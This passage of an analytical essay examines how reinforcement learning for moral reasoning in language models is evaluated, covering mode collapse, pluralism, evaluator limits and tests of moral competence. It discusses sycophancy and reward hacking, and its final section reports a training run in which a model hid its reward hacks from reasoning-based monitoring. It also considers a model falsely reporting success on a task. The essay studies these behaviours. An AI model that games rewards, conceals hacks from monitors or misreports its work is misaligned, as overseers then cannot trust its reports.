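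The formula exaggerates differences when $\tau$ is small. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 80% of dilemmas and each of the other frameworks' actions in 40% would get a utilitarian score of 0.965. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because two frameworks often favour the same action.) A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean the model made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time.

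The training was also unstable. The deontological score peaked at step 75 of 150 and then declined, and the virtue-ethics score fell below its starting value. An and Du suggest that the base model already leaned towards virtue ethics and so had little to gain, although a score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve. They report each framework's best score during training, measured on the same 50 test dilemmas, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new dilemmas.

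### What each study counted as success

| Study | Source of the training reward | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Small judge applying expert rubrics | Higher average rubric score |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | The policy's own comparisons of arguments | Stable verdicts, resistance to the user's framing, correct morals of fables |
| Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues | Reward model or GPT-OSS | Agreement with crowdworkers' labels |
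| An and Du | Program checking Claude's labels and keywords | Choosing one framework's action in new dilemmas |

The same policy can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. An and Du's utilitarian model ended with scores of 0.014 for deontology and 0.022 for virtue ethics. They count this as a success because they wanted a model committed to one framework. A developer who wanted a model to present several defensible views would consider the same result severe mode collapse.

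Suppose a policy stopped giving one of two equally defensible answers to every dilemma. Its average rubric score would stay the same, and its verdicts would change less often when the order of the options was swapped. Its alignment score would rise if the answers it kept were the ones that fit the chosen framework. Testing it against the ETHICS labels would not reveal the loss, because the dataset's main tasks leave out such dilemmas.

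To detect mode collapse, researchers would need to sample many answers to each dilemma before and after training, sort them by the action they recommend and their main reason, and count how many defensible positions remain. They could start with the 30 dilemmas for which Chiu and colleagues' experts argued both sides.

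## Whether variety and a reliable score show that answers are ethically sound

Counting the defensible positions that survive training requires first deciding which positions are defensible. A diversity measure and a score that the policy has not learned to exploit are not enough to decide this, even together. Ethically sound answers are justifiable on moral grounds, whatever score they get. A developer who finds that a policy gives several different answers and does not exploit the evaluator can conclude that those answers are ethically sound only by also assuming that the evaluator's score tracks moral soundness.

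### What each half of the argument supports

The Vendi score and the mean embedding distance depend only on how the answers in a set differ from one another, so they do not show whether any answer is ethically sound. If an employer asks for a pretext to dismiss a pregnant worker, four replies with four different pretexts could score well on both. Soundness depends on what each answer recommends and the reasons it gives. For example, "Return the wallet, because there may be a camera" recommends the right act for a reason that does not apply where there is no camera.

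Answers can also vary because a model has no settled view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a point Haas and colleagues make in a road map, that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a single stable one. Two opposite answers to a dilemma may be two considered positions or an accident of sampling, and the diversity score is the same in both cases.

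A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, faults included. Suppose the reference model advises a daughter to give up her job for an ailing parent in 80% of samples, but gives a son that advice in only 30%. A judge that scores one answer at a time may rate every answer as reasonable and give them all the same score. The policy that maximises the penalised reward then keeps both percentages, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reference model is seldom neutral. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which language models leaned towards the views of male, White, American, liberal and wealthy people.

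Whether a policy has hacked its reward depends on what the developers meant the score to measure. If a company builds a reward model to predict which replies please customers, a policy that pleases them by flattery has not hacked its reward. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes this tendency, known as sycophancy, in which models trained to match users' beliefs produce answers that appeal to evaluators rather than truthful ones. Even when developers do aim at moral quality, the policy learns the evaluator's standard for it. The small judge that Zhang and colleagues used for moral dilemmas had learned to reproduce GPT-5's grades, so even a perfect copy would have taught the policy GPT-5's standard, right or wrong.

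### A persuasive wrong answer

A woman manages her elderly mother's savings. She wants to borrow from them for a house deposit without telling her mother, who is of sound mind, and asks a model for advice. Answer A is to ask her mother first. Answer B is to leave the savings alone and borrow from a bank. Answer C is to take the money quietly, because she will inherit it anyway and a discussion would only upset her mother. Answer D is a paragraph about the history of mortgages.

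Assume that C is wrong, because the money belongs to someone who can still decide what to do with it. C is also warm and well argued, and the evaluator scores A, B and C at 1 and D at 0. With the reference probabilities used throughout, training produces the following policies.

| Policy | A, B, C, D (%) | Average score | Sound answers (A or B) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
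| Reference model | 50, 30, 5, 15 | 0.85 | 80% | 3.1 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 59, 35, 6, 0 | 1.00 | 94% | 2.3 |
| Good scores equalised (MARA or inverse scaling) | 33, 33, 33, 0 | 1.00 | 67% | 3.0 |
| Collapsed onto A | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.0 |

Equalising the high-scoring answers raises C from about 6% to 33%. The three trained policies have the same average score, but the more varied ones give bad advice more often. The last row also shows that a policy can be sound without being varied. A model that always tells a carer not to hit a patient who refuses to eat has collapsed onto one recommendation, and it should not recover the others.

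Someone could object that the equalised policy does exploit its evaluator. If the developers meant the score to measure soundness, this fits the definition of reward hacking, because the score rose from 0.85 to 1.00 while the share of sound answers fell from 80% to 67%. But the objection depends on knowing that C is wrong. A developer would need a better evaluator to learn this, and one that also scored C highly would reveal no exploitation.

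The objection doesn't apply to the second row, where the score and the share of sound answers rise together. The policy therefore hasn't hacked the score by any standard, but about one user in 17 still gets advice to take the money.

The example shows that the inference can fail, but not how often real evaluators give top marks to answers like C. If C were instead a defensible minority view, equalising would do no harm and might do some good, but the probabilities, scores and diversity measures would be the same. A developer therefore cannot use them to determine which case applies.

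### What the two checks are good for

Both checks still rule out real failures. If a policy always replies with a short, empty text that the judge wrongly accepts, it gives no moral guidance, and either check could reveal this. A policy that has dropped every minority position cannot offer one to a user whose situation calls for it. Passing both checks is therefore some evidence that a policy's answers are ethically sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often an unsound policy would also pass.

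Variety can also make errors easier to notice. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a viewpoint's blind spots often become apparent only through contrast with another viewpoint, an idea they trace to John Stuart Mill. One of their examples is primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy had emphasised the role of males, a bias that became apparent only when more women entered the field.

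Variety benefits a user only if they see more than one answer. Suppose the policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. A user who draws four samples has a 79% chance of seeing C next to at least one answer that contradicts it. If the policy always gave C, the four samples would agree, which might reassure the user. But most people ask once, and from the first policy they have a 33% chance of getting C with nothing to compare it to.

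The researchers in the primate example also had different experiences. Four samples from one model share the same training data, so they may share a blind spot, however much their wording and recommendations differ.

### When several answers are morally required

Variety matters morally when people can reasonably disagree, but that doesn't settle how a model should respond to the disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic, and only one requires its samples to differ.

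| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Can repeated samples all be the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Yes, if each sample presents them all |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies | Yes, for any one perspective |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | No, unless the population is unanimous |

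Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The model should present all such answers, as a set or combined in one response.

A person facing a contested decision, such as whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, would benefit more from one reply that explains the main options and the reasons for each than from an option drawn at random. A policy that gives this reply every time would have a Vendi score of 1, but one that gives each of three reasonable answers a third of the time shows each user only one of them.

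Someone still has to decide which answers the window includes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and setting a minimum level of support. A threshold of 10% would admit a prejudice that 30% of people hold and exclude a reform that only 5% support so far, even if the reform is right. Sorensen and colleagues also allow developers to filter out unreasonable answers, and they warn of false balance, where a model presents a weak position as equal in support to a strong one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they add that the models of the time did this poorly.

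Steerable pluralism suits a user who wants to know what a particular tradition implies. A Catholic student may want the Catholic teaching on a dilemma and not need the other views. Here, too, someone must decide which perspectives are acceptable, and a crude label can reduce the people it describes to a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it is flawed as a rule for giving advice, because the model repeats common opinions often even if they are harmful. If 15% of a population approved of beating schoolchildren, a teacher who asked about discipline would get that recommendation 15% of the time. The definition also needs a target population, and it is unclear which one to use for a general assistant with users in every country.

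When a model acts instead of advising, variety between samples can be unfair. A system that ranks patients for treatment shouldn't put one ahead of another with the same condition because it happened to sample a different ethical theory for each. A lottery can be fair when people have equal claims, but someone should openly decide to use one.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model with human feedback to present several perspectives. An earlier approach, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several community-specific ones and needed another model to summarise their outputs. Training one model is simpler, but a learned evaluator of such answers can wrongly accept or reject a perspective, just as it can misjudge a single piece of advice.

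*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) criticises all three kinds of pluralism for explaining too little about how people organise and contest values. It draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that a distribution of opinions reflects people's power and social position as well as their beliefs. For instance, a workplace survey might show little support for a complaint that junior staff are afraid to make. The paper adds that a model should not present or act on every preference that people express.

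These distinctions also limit a conclusion drawn from the MoReBench experiments. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes using the evaluator's rewards to determine whether training needs to preserve diversity. This is a sensible way to choose an algorithm that will score well, but it cannot show whether users are owed several answers. An evaluator that wrongly gives low scores to every position but one would produce rewards that make diversity seem unnecessary.

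### Soundness as endorsement and as an independent standard

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral answer sound, and the disagreement affects what a learned evaluator could show. Some hold that an answer is sound because suitable people would endorse it or a suitable procedure would lead to it, where "suitable" might mean well informed, impartial and willing to hear everyone affected. Others hold that an answer can be unsound even if all such people endorse it. On their view, for example, torturing an animal for fun is wrong because of what it does to the animal, and would remain wrong if everybody came to approve.

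If people's endorsement is what makes an answer ethically sound, a reward model at least measures the right kind of thing, because it predicts what people approve of. But it rarely learns from suitable judges. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked answers for pay, without hearing from anyone the advice would affect. To show that high-scoring answers are sound, a developer would have to show that the raters' choices match those of better-informed and more impartial people, that the reward model predicts the raters' choices, and that the policy doesn't exploit the reward model. Tests for reward hacking address the third condition and sometimes the second.

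If an answer's ethical soundness doesn't depend on whether judges endorse it, the evaluator's score is only evidence of soundness. Even if the evaluator perfectly predicted what ideal judges would endorse, we would still need an argument that ideal judges tend to be right.

The two views also treat answer C differently. Suppose C would still convince everyone, including the mother, after they had full information and had reflected for a long time. On the endorsement view, C would then not be wrong, so the counterexample works only if the evaluator and the suitable judges disagree. Such disagreement is easy to find in practice. On the independent view, C could be wrong even if they agreed.

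Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made well known, is compatible with both views. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises each in light of the other until they fit together. One philosopher may take the result to define what is sound for that person, while another may take it as the best available evidence of it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that the method doesn't require starting from a particular moral stance, but argues that attempts to turn it into a computational account of ethics are misguided unless they also analyse the moral concepts involved. A policy trained on scores for separate answers doesn't carry out this process, because nothing in the training requires its advice on one case to fit its advice on another.

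In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the rich content of human values, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. They propose instead aligning a system with standards appropriate to its social role, and say that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. In the savings example, a financial adviser's duty to protect the mother's interests would count against C even if most raters liked it. The proposal is closer to the endorsement view, except that people endorse a standard for the role rather than one answer over another.

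González Barman and colleagues want human feedback to come from a wider range of people. They argue that a homogeneous group of raters passes on its political leanings and overlooks what others would notice. They draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who treats the outcome of an open discussion among diverse participants as objective in one useful sense. Standard training involves no such discussion, because raters work separately and the reward model merges their choices. A wider group changes which answer the majority prefers, but with a small $\beta$ the policy still drops the answers that the minority prefers.

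*Governing AI through character*, a sociological study of the public texts of the AI company Anthropic, calls this kind of merging "moral compression". An organisation turns disagreements and possible harms into a score, a label or a ranked list, which makes training possible but also determines how people can still disagree. A rater who thinks nobody should answer a question can only rank the answers, so the score doesn't record the objection.

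### How closely models match people on moral questions

How well an LLM judge reproduces people's judgement matters if ethical soundness depends on what people would endorse, or if their judgement is good evidence of it. Agreement rates between two models, such as Zhang and colleagues' judge and GPT-5, do not measure how well either model matches human judgement.

Evidence comparing models with people is mixed. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Grizzard and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT's moral judgements agreed only weakly with human ones once the researchers looked beyond correlation. Correlation can miss large disagreements. If people rated the wrongness of four acts at 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 9, and a model rated them at 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation would be perfect even though each model rating was five points higher than the human one.

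A constant error of this kind would do little harm in training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. Errors in ranking answers to the same prompt matter much more, and a correlation across different acts is weak evidence about them. A judge may correctly rate theft as worse than lateness and still score a clever excuse for theft as highly as honest advice.

Zhu and Lazar themselves are more optimistic about models' ability to identify relevant considerations. They had models write rubrics for 100 MoReBench dilemmas and measured how much of the human experts' rubrics these covered. Three leading models covered between 84% and 89%. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86%, although its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas met only 54% of the human rubrics by weight. Models may therefore be able to identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers.

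However, a list of criteria has many chances to mention a point, and another language model decided whether each point was there. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it, and that their results do not show whether models judge for the right reasons. A judge that supplies rewards has to assess how an answer weighs considerations, which is harder than checking whether it mentions them. C, for example, mentions the mother's feelings but gives them the wrong role.

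People's approval of a model's moral reasoning is not a reliable guide either. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) found that people rated a language model's explanations of why acts were wrong above those written by other people, especially for acts that harmed someone. The study suggests using passages by people trained in ethics as a harder comparison. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. Such ratings measure how convincing the text is, so a convincing answer like C could score well.

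### Tests of moral competence

The road map by Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) separates moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, with help from co-author and philosopher Joshua May, defines performance as producing morally appropriate answers and competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has read most published dilemmas and the commentary on them can perform well by repeating what it has read. Haas and colleagues therefore call for new questions whose answers cannot be in the model's training data, including one in which artificial insemination would make a father his child's half-brother.

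Most existing tests measure performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgements. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) adds, from the same survey, that studies examining a model's justifications usually check surface features or collect subjective ratings, without testing whether the reasoning supports the decision.

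Blind assessment by experts would be a better test than another score. Philosophers and people with experience of the situation would read answers without knowing which policy produced them or how the evaluator had scored them. They would judge the recommendation and its reasons separately. They should also work without the training rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues found on medical prompts that judges with the rubric can prefer answers that judges without it reject.

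Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, organise such an assessment by grading whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs their importance, attaches moral reasons to them, reaches a coherent judgement, and recognises when it needs more information. The last ability matters in the savings example, where a good adviser might first ask whether the mother can still manage her own affairs. They also criticise the usual test cases for pointing out the relevant features in advance, which real requests rarely do.

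Expert assessment has limits. In the 2024 study of moral explanations, people could often tell the language model's text from human text, so hiding the author's name may not make an assessment blind. Experts also disagree, and if soundness is independent of what experts think, they can all be wrong.

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the moral problem or on its presentation. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues describe models giving opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the questions were multiple choice or asked for a short open reply. A policy that gives varied answers often contradicts itself even when the wording stays the same, so the tester needs many samples for each wording. The total variation distance between the distributions of recommended actions for two wordings then measures how much the wording matters.

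A policy that always recommends C is perfectly stable, so stability is not enough. The same measure can also test whether recommendations change when they should. In the road map's example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when it keeps a surprise party secret, while telling the lie on a Monday rather than a Tuesday makes no difference. The next table applies this to the savings example, with invented figures for how often a policy recommends taking the money.

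| Policy | Original request | The mother has offered the money | The user mentions a sad film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the relevant fact | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Always cautious | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Easily distracted | 5% | 90% | 40% |

The always cautious policy is perfectly stable, but it does not respond to the mother's offer. A policy that had collapsed onto one kind of advice for every prompt would behave the same way. The distracted policy responds to the offer but also to the film, which moves its recommendations by a distance of 0.35. An error of that size is realistic, since Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context moved models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

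These tests don't need a complete answer key, but someone still has to decide which changes are morally relevant. It is easy to decide that the day of the week is irrelevant, but hard to decide whether it matters that the mother once promised the money to a grandchild. Customs also differ, and according to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues suggest that culturally specific evaluations may need a global initiative.

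*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a human standard by testing structural conditions for moral competence before anyone defines which values the model should have. Such a test could expose a model that imitates moral argument without stable commitments, but it could not by itself show that a model's commitments are good, because a person can hold cruel values coherently.

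Testing reasons is even harder, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, compared how closely models followed the intended decision process with how accurate their outputs were. In one domain, models with very different process scores reached similar accuracy, so no one could have told from the outputs alone which values each model was applying. Changing one fact at a time helps, because a consideration that a model cites but that never affects its recommendation is probably not one of the reasons for it.

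### Approved text and actual conduct

All the evaluators described so far score text. A model that acts as an agent can write something that scores well and do something else, and training on the text may widen the gap between what it writes and what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. During training, the frequency of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the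 reasoning caused the decline.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, since $1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$. On the same assumption, openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related terms fell much more, probably because the two figures count different things. But an evaluator that read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the model's conduct got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this run to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

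The run was small and concerned shortcuts on tasks rather than moral dilemmas. It is still relevant to moral training because the evaluators in moral training experiments also reward what the policy writes. A policy could learn to recommend honesty in every dilemma without becoming more honest in reports on its own work.

A test of conduct would put the model in a situation where the ethical action puts it at a disadvantage, such as admitting that it failed a task when a false report would earn a higher grade. The testers would check the files and logs to see what the model did, and would separately ask it what an agent in that position ought to do. If the model had made a false report, varied and well-argued answers to that question would be weak evidence that it is ethically sound.
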